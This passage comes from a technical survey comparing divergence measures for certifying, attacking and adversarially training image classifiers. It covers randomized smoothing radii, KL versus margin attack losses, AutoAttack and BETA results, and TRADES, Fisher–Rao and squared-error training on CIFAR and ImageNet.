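(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This formula uses the exact shapes of the two noise distributions, while a divergence reduces their difference to one number. The table compares the radii for σ = 1.

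| Method | a = 0.70, b = 0.20 | a = 0.999, b = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 0.54 | 1.17 |
| Hellinger | 0.56 | 1.59 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.57 | 2.35 |
| Rényi, best order | 0.58 | 2.58 |
| Total variation | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Exact Gaussian comparison | 0.68 | 3.09 |

Total variation comes closest to the exact radius for the uncertain prediction but falls far behind for the confident one. Hayes (2020) found the same pattern in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*. Hayes also ranked KL divergence below the Hellinger distance, but used a formula for the KL divergence between Gaussians that omits a factor of ½. With the correct factor, KL(q‖p) always gives a radius at least as large as the Hellinger distance does. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, also reports that exact worst-case comparisons have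 performed best.

Divergences remain useful when an exact comparison is difficult. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues extended smoothing to arbitrary noise distributions in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020). Their method covers every noise distribution within a given f-divergence of the original and uses convex optimisation to check whether any could change the prediction. *CRFL* (2021) applies the same idea to federated learning by adding noise to the shared model's parameters instead of its inputs. It uses KL divergence to certify predictions against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that malicious participants train into the model. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses the Hellinger distance to bound how much a model's average loss can rise when the data change, and scales to ImageNet.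 Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, use the radius from KL(q‖p) in a guarantee on both a classifier's robustness and its error on new data.

Gaussian smoothing has a basic limitation under all of these measures, because its radius limits the total length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by ε gives a perturbation of length about 55ε. With σ = 0.25, even the exact radius for a = 0.999 and b = 0.001 covers only changes of up to 0.014 per pixel, less than half the usual limit of 0.031. Hayes shows that other noise distributions in the same family do not solve the problem, because the certified radius for high-dimensional inputs shrinks towards zero as the limit on the perturbation becomes more like a limit on each pixel.

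Khilji and colleagues describe a case where the exact Gaussian formula fails but divergence certificates can still work. Some systems discard noisy inputs on which the classifier is unsure and calculate the answer shares only from the rest, so the remaining noise is no longer Gaussian. In their one-dimensional example, the system keeps only values below −1 or above 1 and gives the two sides different labels. With σ = 1 and the noise centred at −0.1, 57.6% of the remaining answers are the left label. The Gaussian formula certifies a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. The researchers also attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images on a published model with such a filter, and confirmed 12 cases where the answer changed within the certified radius.

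A divergence certificate remains valid if the variance of the remaining noise has a known upper limit in every direction, both at the original input and around it. Khilji and colleagues designed a filter with this property and tested it on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set with the same classes as CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.2, Rényi divergence certified 892 correct answers, KL(p‖q) certified 829, and a more general method, which counts discarded inputs in the total when calculating shares, certified 725. At a radius of 0.5, Rényi divergence certified 381 and the other two certified none. KL(p‖q) could not have certified any, because its threshold never exceeds ln 2, which limits the radius to 0.29 at the noise level they used. Smoothing without a filter certified more answers than any of the three, with 948 at the smaller radius and 529 at the larger, so the filter brought no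 benefit here.

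## Which measure makes the strongest perturbations

An attacker who may change each pixel only slightly must choose a quantity to maximise. Some attackers want the model to give a wrong answer, while others want to change the whole class-probability vector, for instance because another program uses the probabilities. Researchers have proposed maximising KL divergence, cross-entropy, logit margins and combinations of these. In experiments, the choice of quantity often changes a model's measured robust accuracy by several percentage points.

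### Virtual adversarial training

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) used KL divergence to train classifiers when few images have labels. The method searches for the perturbation that changes the model's prediction most, then trains the model so that this perturbation changes the prediction less. As in the later TRADES, the search needs no label.

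Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, gave a fuller account. Attackers who maximise cross-entropy can take its gradient at the original input and follow it. This fails for KL divergence, whose gradient is zero there, so the method uses the second-order term, which is ½ rᵀHr for a small perturbation r. Here H is the Fisher information matrix from the previous section, and the method looks for its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so H has more than nine million entries, and the method finds the eigenvector without computing them:

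1. Choose a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the KL divergence at the perturbation ξd, where ξ is tiny (one millionth in the experiments). The gradient is zero at the original input and grows linearly around it, so the result is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary, then multiply d by the allowed length.

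This is called power iteration. The random direction is a mixture of eigenvectors, and each multiplication by H scales every component by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates. One round was enough in the experiments. With two classes, this is because H has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so a single multiplication gives the right direction exactly.

Miyato and colleagues also trained networks on random perturbations, without power iteration. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 18.56% for random perturbations and 14.87% for virtual adversarial ones. The direction of the perturbation matters for training, but this comparison does not measure how often each kind of perturbation changes the predicted class.

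### Which way to go

The quadratic approximation is the same for r and −r, but usually only one of them leads towards the decision boundary, where two classes tie. With two classes, the random start in step 1 determines the sign, and either sign is equally likely. In *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) instead compute the KL divergence for both signs and keep the sign that gives the larger value.

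They prove that this picks the right sign for small perturbations of a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose class 1 leads with probability p_1, and a perturbation changes the gap between the logits from g to g + s:

1. The KL divergence is ln(1 + e^(g+s)) − ln(1 + e^g) − p_1 s.
2. Expanding this to third order gives ½ p_1 p_2 s² − (1/6) p_1 p_2 (p_1 − p_2) s³.
3. The squared term ignores the sign of s, but the cubic term does not. A step towards the boundary, where s is negative, gives a KL divergence larger by about (1/3) p_1 p_2 (p_1 − p_2)|s|³.

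For p = (0.70, 0.30) and a change of 1 in the logit gap, the quadratic approximation is 0.105 in both directions. The exact values are 0.116 towards the boundary and 0.090 away from it.

In a deep network, the direction with the larger divergence can still point away from the boundary, because KL divergence responds to small local fluctuations in the probabilities. Kim, Choi and Kim illustrated this by moving MNIST digits along the chosen direction. The moved digits looked much like the originals when the network was trained without the virtual adversarial penalty, but like mixtures of two digits when it was trained with the penalty, which smooths out such fluctuations.

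### Gradient ascent on KL divergence

An attacker can also avoid relying on the quadratic approximation by following the KL gradient for several steps, as the search in TRADES does. The search has to start at a small random displacement d, where the gradient is about Hd. Its first step is therefore one round of power iteration, except that it takes the sign of each entry instead of rescaling the vector. As a result, the first step can also be in the wrong direction.

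The table shows gradients with respect to the logits for an original prediction of p = (0.990, 0.008, 0.002), where class 1 is correct. The random displacement lowered the model's confidence in the first case and raised it in the second.

| Quantity to maximise | Gradient at q = (0.980, 0.016, 0.004) | Gradient at q = (0.995, 0.004, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | (−0.010, 0.008, 0.002) | (0.005, −0.004, −0.001) |
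| Total variation | (−0.020, 0.016, 0.004) | (0.005, −0.004, −0.001) |
| Cross-entropy | (−0.020, 0.016, 0.004) | (−0.005, 0.004, 0.001) |
| Logit margin | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

In the second case, KL divergence and total variation push the logit of class 1 further up, because any move away from p increases both measures. Cross-entropy and the margin push it down in both cases, because they use the label, which determines the direction of the attack. An attacker without labels can substitute the predicted class, which gives the same gradients whenever the prediction is correct.

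Over a longer distance, KL divergence grows faster towards the decision boundary than away from it. For this p, raising the logit of class 1 by one unit adds at most 0.01 to the divergence, while lowering it by one unit can add almost 0.99 once the logit is low enough. But a gradient only measures the slope at the current point, so a search can start in the wrong direction. Restarting from several random points makes it more likely that at least one search moves towards the boundary.

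The gradients differ greatly in size, but this usually doesn't affect the attack. When the limit is on how much each pixel can change, the attacker uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so multiplying the whole gradient by a positive constant changes nothing. In the first case, the gradients for KL divergence, total variation and cross-entropy are roughly proportional, so they lead to the same step. The margin can lead to a different step because it ignores class 3.

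### Softmax saturation

Size does matter when a gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent. If c is the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

−(1 − q_c)∇z_c + Σ q_i ∇z_i

where the sum covers the wrong classes. Suppose the logit of class c is far ahead of the others. In 32-bit arithmetic, q_c rounds to exactly 1 once the lead exceeds about 17, and the first term disappears. The attack then raises the wrong classes' logits without trying to lower the correct one. At a lead of about 100, the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero as well, and no gradient is left.

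KL divergence and total variation have the same weakness because they also depend on the softmax probabilities. If p and q both round to the same one-hot vector, the KL gradient q − p is zero.

Saturation can make a weak model look robust. Robust accuracy counts every failed attack as a success for the model, so it stays close to ordinary accuracy when the attack cannot change the inputs. Croce and Hein found this in the CIFAR-10 defence mentioned earlier. The margin avoids the problem because its gradient contains no probabilities that could round to zero.

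A margin cannot help if the gradients are wrong for some other reason. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) studied a defence that applies random rotations, blurs and other transformations to an image before classifying it. An earlier evaluation of the defence had used small neural networks to approximate the gradients of these transformations. On a version of the defence with exact gradients available, the same cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 65% with the approximate gradients and 26% with the exact ones.

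### A larger change can leave the answer alone

Cross-entropy can also mislead an attacker who has perfect gradients and finds the true maximum. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example of two possible predictions. The table gives a ten-class version. The original prediction gives probability 0.91 to class 1, the correct class, and 0.01 to each of the others. One perturbation changes this to A = (0.11, 0.09, 0.10, …, 0.10), and another changes it to B = (0.486, 0.506, 0.001, …, 0.001).

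| Measure | A (answer still correct) | B (answer wrong) | Attacker prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.21 | 0.72 | A |
| KL(p‖q) | 1.72 | 0.72 | A |
| Total variation | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Logit margin | −0.10 | 0.04 | B |

Prediction A spreads the lost probability so evenly that no wrong class overtakes class 1. Only the margin leads the attacker to B.

The maximum cross-entropy over all allowed perturbations can show whether an attack can succeed if it is low or high enough. If it is below ln 2, the correct class always keeps more than half the probability, so no attack can succeed. If it exceeds ln K, where K is the number of classes, the correct class has less than 1/K of the probability at the maximum, so another class must be ahead and an attack can succeed. With ten classes, a maximum between 0.69 and 2.30 leaves the question open. With two classes, the two limits coincide,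 and cross-entropy is an increasing function of the margin.

Robey and colleagues prove that if the margin's largest value over all allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that achieves it changes the classifier's answer. If the largest value is zero or less, no allowed perturbation makes the classifier rank a wrong class above the correct one. The proof holds for any classifier, but it assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, which gradient ascent does not guarantee.

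Their attack, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), works as follows:

1. For each wrong class j, start a separate perturbation.
2. Use gradient ascent to raise z_j − z_c, returning to the allowed range after every step.
3. After a fixed number of steps, keep the perturbation with the largest margin.

Running a separate search for each wrong class keeps the attacker from committing too early to the one that scores highest at the start. It also multiplies the computation by the number of wrong classes, which is 9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet.

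### Attack results

Croce and Hein made the broadest comparison of losses, attacking 43 models with a limit on how much each pixel could change. They used projected gradient ascent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, and their own Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD begins with large steps, halves their size when progress stalls and then resumes from the best point so far. All versions had the same number of steps. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. DLR is the margin divided by a spread of logits.

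| Search | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while the better search lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. Some of the 43 defences hide their gradients, which may exaggerate the average advantage of the margin losses. On individual models, the plain margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The three losses performed almost equally on models trained to resist perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

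Croce and Hein nevertheless kept cross-entropy in AutoAttack, the set of four attacks they recommend as a minimum test. It combines Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on targeted DLR against nine classes, and two existing attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Under AutoAttack, 13 of the more than 50 models tested had a robust accuracy over 10 points below the published figure. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of attacks. Its program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that give the most improvement per extra step.

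BETA uses only the margin and, according to Robey and colleagues, matches AutoAttack on leading robust CIFAR-10 models. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) reports that at ε = 8/255, BETA used 30 steps from a single start for each of the nine wrong classes, or about 270 gradient computations, while AutoAttack ran its four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts.

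The ranking of the margin losses depends on the search method. Yamamura and colleagues tested ten ImageNet models with ε = 4/255 and 5,000 images. With Auto-PGD, the plain margin gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on all ten models, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. With ReACG, which makes larger moves between points, DLR gave the lower robust accuracy on eight of the ten. For a ConvNeXt-L network, for example, robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 60.56% with the margin and 60.94% with DLR, while under ReACG it was 59.78% and 59.54%.

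Attackers can also combine a margin loss with a comparison to the original prediction. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) add a term to the margin loss that uses the model's output on the unperturbed image to guide the search. They report stronger attacks than existing methods on several defences. The comparison therefore seems to help find better gradient directions, even when the goal is still to change the predicted class.

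Against randomized defences, the strength of an attack also depends on when the attacker averages. The defence that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked classifies several randomly transformed copies of an image and averages the probabilities. Averaging the copies' cross-entropies gave the weakest attack, and taking the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities gave a stronger one. The strongest attacks averaged the logits, then computed either the margin or the cross-entropy. Much of the benefit therefore came from averaging before softmax, which made the gradients less variable, rather than from the margin formula.

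Their full attack combined the new loss with a change to how gradients pass through the network and several momentum terms used at once. With ε = 16/255, it reduced accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, from 89% to 6%, while the standard attack reduced it only to 71%. The momentum change alone brought accuracy down to 23%, and the new loss and gradient method without momentum brought it down to 51%, so the search method mattered at least as much as the loss on this defence. The full attack gained much less on CIFAR-10, where it reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with 34% for the standard attack.

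### Adding KL divergence to cross-entropy

In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose two attacks meant to disturb the whole prediction. They are concerned about "pseudo-attacks", which raise the loss but leave the predicted class unchanged, like the perturbation that leads to prediction A above.

Their first attack maximises the sum of the cross-entropy and KL(p‖q) over several signed steps. Apart from a constant, this sum is twice the cross-entropy of q with a soft label halfway between the true label and p. For p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) with class 1 correct, the soft label is (0.85, 0.10, 0.05). For a confident correct prediction such as (0.990, 0.008, 0.002), it is (0.995, 0.004, 0.001), and the attack barely differs from one on cross-entropy alone. Maximising the sum can also still produce pseudo-attacks.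 In the ten-class example, the sum is 3.92 for A and 1.44 for B, so the attacker prefers A.

The second attack uses the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix F, as virtual adversarial training does, but computes it exactly:

1. For each class i, compute the gradient of ln p_i with respect to the pixels and multiply it by √p_i.
2. Take the dot product of every pair of these vectors. This gives a K × K matrix, which has only 100 entries for CIFAR-10.
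3. Find the leading eigenvector of this small matrix. Adding up the vectors from step 1, with its entries as weights, gives the leading eigenvector of F.
4. Change each pixel by ε according to the sign of the corresponding entry.

This method takes one gradient per class and no random start. However, an eigenvector can point either way, and the published algorithm does not compare the two directions. The eigenvector is also optimal only for small perturbations of limited Euclidean length, and it is generally no longer optimal after step 4 takes the signs of its entries.

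The main results concern training, so they are only indirect evidence about attack strength. Wei and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on perturbations from each method, then tested them on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack with perturbations limited to a straight-line length of 0.5. Robust accuracy was 62.37% after training on cross-entropy perturbations, 64.93% with TRADES, 70.15% with the combined loss and 70.47% with the Fisher eigenvector. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the combined loss did slightly better than the eigenvector, at 24.30% against 23.20%. They suggest that F is harder to estimate with so many classes and that a single step is less reliable.

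These gains may not come from the KL term. Varying its weight between 0.1 and 2 made little difference, even though at 0.1 the loss is close to plain cross-entropy. Other differences between the training runs could explain part of the 8-point gap. TRADES changes the training loss as well as the perturbations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attacking with KL divergence.

Wei and colleagues also plotted the model's confidence in its predicted class after an attack. The model remained highly confident on many examples from the Carlini–Wagner margin attack, while its confidence fell sharply under the Fisher attack. They interpreted the high confidence as evidence of pseudo-attacks. But a model can also be highly confident in a wrong class, and an attacker who wants a wrong answer has then succeeded.

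### Changing the answer or changing the distribution

The evidence favours a logit margin for an attacker who wants a wrong answer. The margin measures whether the answer has changed, softmax saturation does not affect it, and it gave clearly stronger attacks than cross-entropy across the 43 models. DLR is the safer version for a model whose logits may have an unusual scale. If there is enough compute, a separate search for each wrong class is better than either. Cross-entropy remains useful as a second attack, since no single loss is best on every model.

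For an attacker who wants to change the distribution, the margin is a poor choice because it depends only on the two classes it compares. In the ten-class example, A is the larger disturbance even though the answer stays correct. None of these experiments compared attacks by how far they move the whole prediction, so the argument for any measure is theoretical. The natural choice is the measure that defines the damage, which is total variation if a program samples its answer from the probabilities and KL divergence if the harm comes from ruling out plausible classes. For very small perturbations, all smooth f-divergences increase fastest in the same direction. KL divergence is convenient because power iteration finds that direction with little computation, though the attacker should still try both signs of it.

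### Detecting perturbed inputs

KL divergence can also help a defender detect perturbed images. In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) classify an image before and after a simple transformation and flag it if the KL divergence between the two predictions exceeds a threshold. In a test on ImageNet photographs with an Inception V3 network, using a shift of one pixel horizontally and vertically, the method detected all the Carlini–Wagner examples but only 32% of those from an iterated cross-entropy attack. It also wrongly flagged 9% of unperturbed images. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps its perturbations as small as possible, so its examples probably lie just across the decision boundary, where a slight shift can change the predicted class.

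No single transformation worked well against every attack, so Liu and colleagues fed the KL divergences from nine transformations into a small neural network. The network detected 94% of the perturbed images, and 92% of the images it flagged were perturbed. The best single transformations detected 83% to 84%, and 81% to 85% of the images they flagged were perturbed. None of the three attacks tested was designed to evade detection. An attacker who knows the transformations could look for a perturbation that produces the same wrong answer before and after they are applied, much as Sitawarin and colleagues did against random transformations.

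## Which difference to penalise in training

Adversarial training perturbs training images and then adjusts the network so that the perturbations do less damage. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) note in *SORA* that it remains a leading defence. A defender can compare the prediction on the perturbed image either with the correct label, as Mądry and colleagues do, or with the prediction on the original image, as in TRADES. The defender must also choose a measure for the comparison. KL divergence is traditional, but several groups have reported that other measures work better.

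### How TRADES splits the error

Zhang and colleagues based TRADES on a simple identity. The robust error is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation gives a wrong answer. It is the sum of two parts:

- **Natural error:** the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation.
- **Boundary error:** the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so that a perturbation can change the answer.

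Reducing natural error can increase boundary error. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive on stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. A defender who looks only at robust error would therefore prefer the second classifier, even though it ignores the input.

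Neither error has a useful gradient, because both only count mistakes. Zhang and colleagues replace them with smooth upper bounds. With two classes, the label y is 1 or −1 and the classifier's answer is the sign of a score f(x). Let φ be a decreasing loss with φ(0) at least 1, such as the hinge loss max(1 − u, 0). The bound takes three steps:

1. By a known result, the average of φ(f(x)y) limits how far the natural error exceeds its lowest possible value. For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess loss.
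2. If an input is within ε of the boundary, some allowed x′ makes f(x)f(x′) zero or negative. The loss φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is then at least 1 for any positive λ, so the average of its maximum over x′ is at least the boundary error.
3. Adding the two bounds limits the robust error.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. When they trained a network to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart, the two sides of the inequality differed by less than 0.007.

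The proof covers only two classes. For more classes, TRADES uses an analogous loss without the guarantee. If p is the prediction on the original image and q the prediction on the perturbed one, the network minimises

−ln p_c + β max KL(p‖q)

where c is the correct class, β is a positive weight and the maximum is over the allowed perturbations. KL divergence therefore appears both in the search for the perturbation and in the penalty. The original paper names cross-entropy as the loss in both terms, while later papers write the second as KL divergence. The search is the same either way, because p is fixed during it. In training p changes too, so a cross-entropy penalty, which includes the entropy of p, would also push the network towards more confident predictions on original images.

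The weight β controls the trade-off between accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy) and accuracy under attack (robust accuracy). Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of gradient ascent. Clean accuracy was 91.3% and robust accuracy 26.5% at β = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 56.6%, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

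In *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, Wu and colleagues attribute part of TRADES's success to its objective being easier than that of standard adversarial training. With two classes, if the clean prediction p lies between the label and the adversarial prediction q, the KL divergence from the label to q is at least the sum of the divergences from the label to p and from p to q. For p = (0.70, 0.30) and q = (0.40, 0.60) with class 1 correct, standard adversarial training has a loss of 0.92, while TRADES with β = 1 has a loss of 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54. The easier objective leaves room for a larger β, but only up to a point. In their CIFAR-10 tests with ResNet-18, robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 48.5% with β = 9. Raising β to 21 reduced it to 47.6% and cut clean accuracy from 79.4% to 75.0%.

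### Eight losses on one network

Pang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of measures. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with eight losses, each at learning rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and attacked it with ten steps of gradient ascent. They used standard adversarial training, which compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the label. The table gives the setting with the highest robust accuracy for each loss.

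| Loss | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 54.63% | 80.59% | 0.1 |
| KL divergence | 53.02% | 82.74% | 0.1 |
| Straight-line distance | 52.74% | 77.98% | 0.05 |
| Squared sum of absolute differences | 52.00% | 81.49% | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 51.85% | 81.27% | 0.05 |
| Sum of absolute differences (twice total variation) | 47.76% | 70.02% | 0.01 |
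| Square root of Jensen–Shannon | 46.49% | 68.50% | 0.01 |
| Largest absolute difference | 46.36% | 65.65% | 0.01 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence and its square root rank any pair of predictions identically, yet their training results differ by more than five points. The ordering of predictions therefore doesn't determine how well a loss trains a network. When the target is a label, six of the eight losses give the same ordering, because each depends only on q_c, the probability of the correct class, and falls as q_c rises. The exceptions are squared error and the straight-line distance.

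These six losses also lead to the same perturbations for a given network and starting point, because the search uses only the sign of the gradient. The differences must therefore arise when the network's parameters change. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the logit of the correct class. The values for squared error are for the case where one wrong class has all the remaining probability.

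| Loss | q_c = 0.01 | q_c = 0.50 | q_c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Squared error | 0.039 | 0.50 | 0.0004 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.023 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| Square root of Jensen–Shannon | 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.029 |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.010 |

The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives a gradient twice as large for an image that the network already classifies correctly with 99% confidence as for one where the correct class has a probability of 1%. The divergence itself gives a gradient almost seven times as large for the 1% image as for the 99% image. Changing the learning rate can't correct this imbalance because it scales all the gradients equally. However, robust accuracy with the square root was still improving at the lowest learning rate, where it rose from 41.86% to 46.49%, so further tuning might have narrowed the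 gap.

Small differences in the first table need similar caution. When the target is a label, the sum of absolute differences is exactly twice the largest difference, so these two losses differ only in scale. But their best results are 1.4 points apart, almost as much as the 1.6 points between squared error and KL divergence.

Squared error did best even though its gradient on confident mistakes is about 25 times smaller than that of KL divergence. Its gradient is largest when q_c is about one third, so training concentrates on images that the network classifies with little confidence. This may be an advantage in adversarial training, where many perturbed images remain misclassified however large the gradient is.

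### Squared error under AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues then tested squared error and KL divergence under AutoAttack, with five training runs for each combination. The table gives the means and standard deviations for perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training method | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | KL divergence | 82.46 ± 0.41% | 48.39 ± 0.14% |
| Standard | Squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14% | 49.41 ± 0.27% |
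| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47 ± 0.12% | 49.14 ± 0.16% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05% | 49.44 ± 0.35% |

In standard training, squared error improved robust accuracy by one point, much more than the variation between runs. In TRADES, it improved robust accuracy by 0.3 points, which could be chance, but it improved clean accuracy by two points. Clipping the squared error at a fixed threshold added at most another 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

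The table compares two training recipes that differ in more than the loss. Training used a learning rate of 0.05 with squared error and 0.1 with KL divergence. Pang and colleagues also decided when to stop each run by using an attack that maximised that run's training loss, so the attack differed between the two losses. Both decisions are reasonable, since each loss has its own best settings.

With squared error, TRADES and standard training produced almost equally robust models. Pang and colleagues prove a related result for metrics. If β is at least 1, the TRADES objective is between 1 and 1 + 2β times the usual robust error. Both bounds follow from the triangle inequality. The result is too loose to explain the near tie, because the upper factor is 13 at β = 6. It also doesn't cover squared error, which is not a metric.

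In *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, Wu and colleagues independently tested squared error in TRADES. It gave 49.04% robust accuracy and 83.94% clean accuracy, while their most robust KL model reached 48.53% and 79.42%. The advantage in robustness was larger when clean accuracy was similar. KL divergence with β = 3 gave 83.62% clean accuracy but only 46.92% robust accuracy. However, their KL version of TRADES with β = 6 was 1.1 points less robust than that of Pang and colleagues, who used the same β and also trained a ResNet-18. Details such as the batch size can therefore matter as much as the choice between these two losses.

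### Fisher–Rao regularization

Picot and colleagues replaced KL divergence in TRADES with the squared Fisher–Rao distance, both in the search for adversarial examples and in the penalty. They first studied a problem with two classes, two input features and a linear classifier, where they could calculate every achievable pair of clean and robust accuracies. As they varied the penalty's weight, the Fisher–Rao solutions covered all the best trade-offs, while the KL solutions missed some, including the one with the highest average of clean and robust accuracy.

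On images, they trained each model five times and tested it under AutoAttack. The CIFAR networks had 34 layers.

| Dataset | Penalty | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | KL divergence | 85.84 ± 0.31% | 50.47 ± 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fisher–Rao | 85.98 ± 0.09% | 51.45 ± 0.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 59.62 ± 0.42% | 25.89 ± 0.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fisher–Rao | 61.03 ± 0.21% | 26.42 ± 0.21% |
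| MNIST | KL divergence | 99.27 ± 0.03% | 94.27 ± 0.18% |
| MNIST | Fisher–Rao | 99.22 ± 0.02% | 94.44 ± 0.14% |

A second comparison by the same researchers weakens the CIFAR-10 result. They retrained TRADES with different settings and got a robust accuracy of 52.12%, higher than the Fisher–Rao model's, and a clean accuracy of 84.79%. The average of clean and robust accuracy was still higher for Fisher–Rao, but only by 0.3 points.

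The penalties also had different weights, 6 for KL and 12 for Fisher–Rao. For nearly equal predictions, KL divergence is about half the squared Fisher–Rao distance, so the Fisher–Rao penalty was about four times as strong for small changes. A stronger penalty would normally reduce clean accuracy, but it did not here. However, each measure was tested at only one weight, so the comparison gives little information about their full trade-offs.

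### Generalized KL loss

Cui and colleagues kept KL divergence but changed its decoupled form, a weighted squared error on logit gaps plus a cross-entropy. In their paper, last updated in June 2026, they test the changes one at a time on CIFAR-100, starting from an improved version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's parameters and gradually increases ε during training.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
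|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form, with the same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared error also trains the perturbed prediction | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Flatter weights as well | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Class-average weights as well | 65.76% | 31.91% |

Flattening raises the weight of each pair of classes, p_j p_k, to the power 0.4. If two leading classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and two unlikely classes have 0.001 each, the leading pair's weight is 120,000 times the unlikely pair's before flattening and about 108 times after. The last change is to compute the weights from probabilities averaged over all images of the correct class.

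Flattening accounted for 1.28 of the 1.62 points gained in robust accuracy. The class averages added only 0.21 points of robust accuracy but brought the largest gain in clean accuracy. The second row gives a rough idea of the noise. Its loss has the same gradients as KL divergence, so the two should train identical models apart from chance and rounding, but their results differ by 0.33 points in clean accuracy and 0.09 in robust accuracy.

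The gain in clean accuracy is uncertain for another reason. Two other tables in the paper list the final model's clean accuracy as 63.40% instead of 65.76%, with the same robust accuracy of 31.91%. The lower figure would make the gain only half a point. Robust accuracy also improved at other perturbation sizes, including some larger than the one used in training. It rose from 53.88% to 55.31% at 2/255 and from 19.17% to 19.98% at 12/255.

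### Do unlikely classes dominate KL divergence?

TRADES has worked less well on ImageNet. Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, found its training unstable there and attributed this to KL divergence. A typical ImageNet prediction has a few large probabilities and nearly 1,000 small ones that don't affect the answer. Wu and colleagues argue that the small ones dominate the sum, and that the loss is most sensitive to the smallest q_i because q_i is in the denominator.

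One way to test this argument is to examine the logit gradient. Suppose the original prediction assigns probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 to the two leading classes and splits the remaining 0.10 equally among 998 unlikely classes. The perturbation changes the leading probabilities to 0.40 and 0.50. It also divides the probabilities of half the unlikely classes by 100 and moves the removed probability to the other half.

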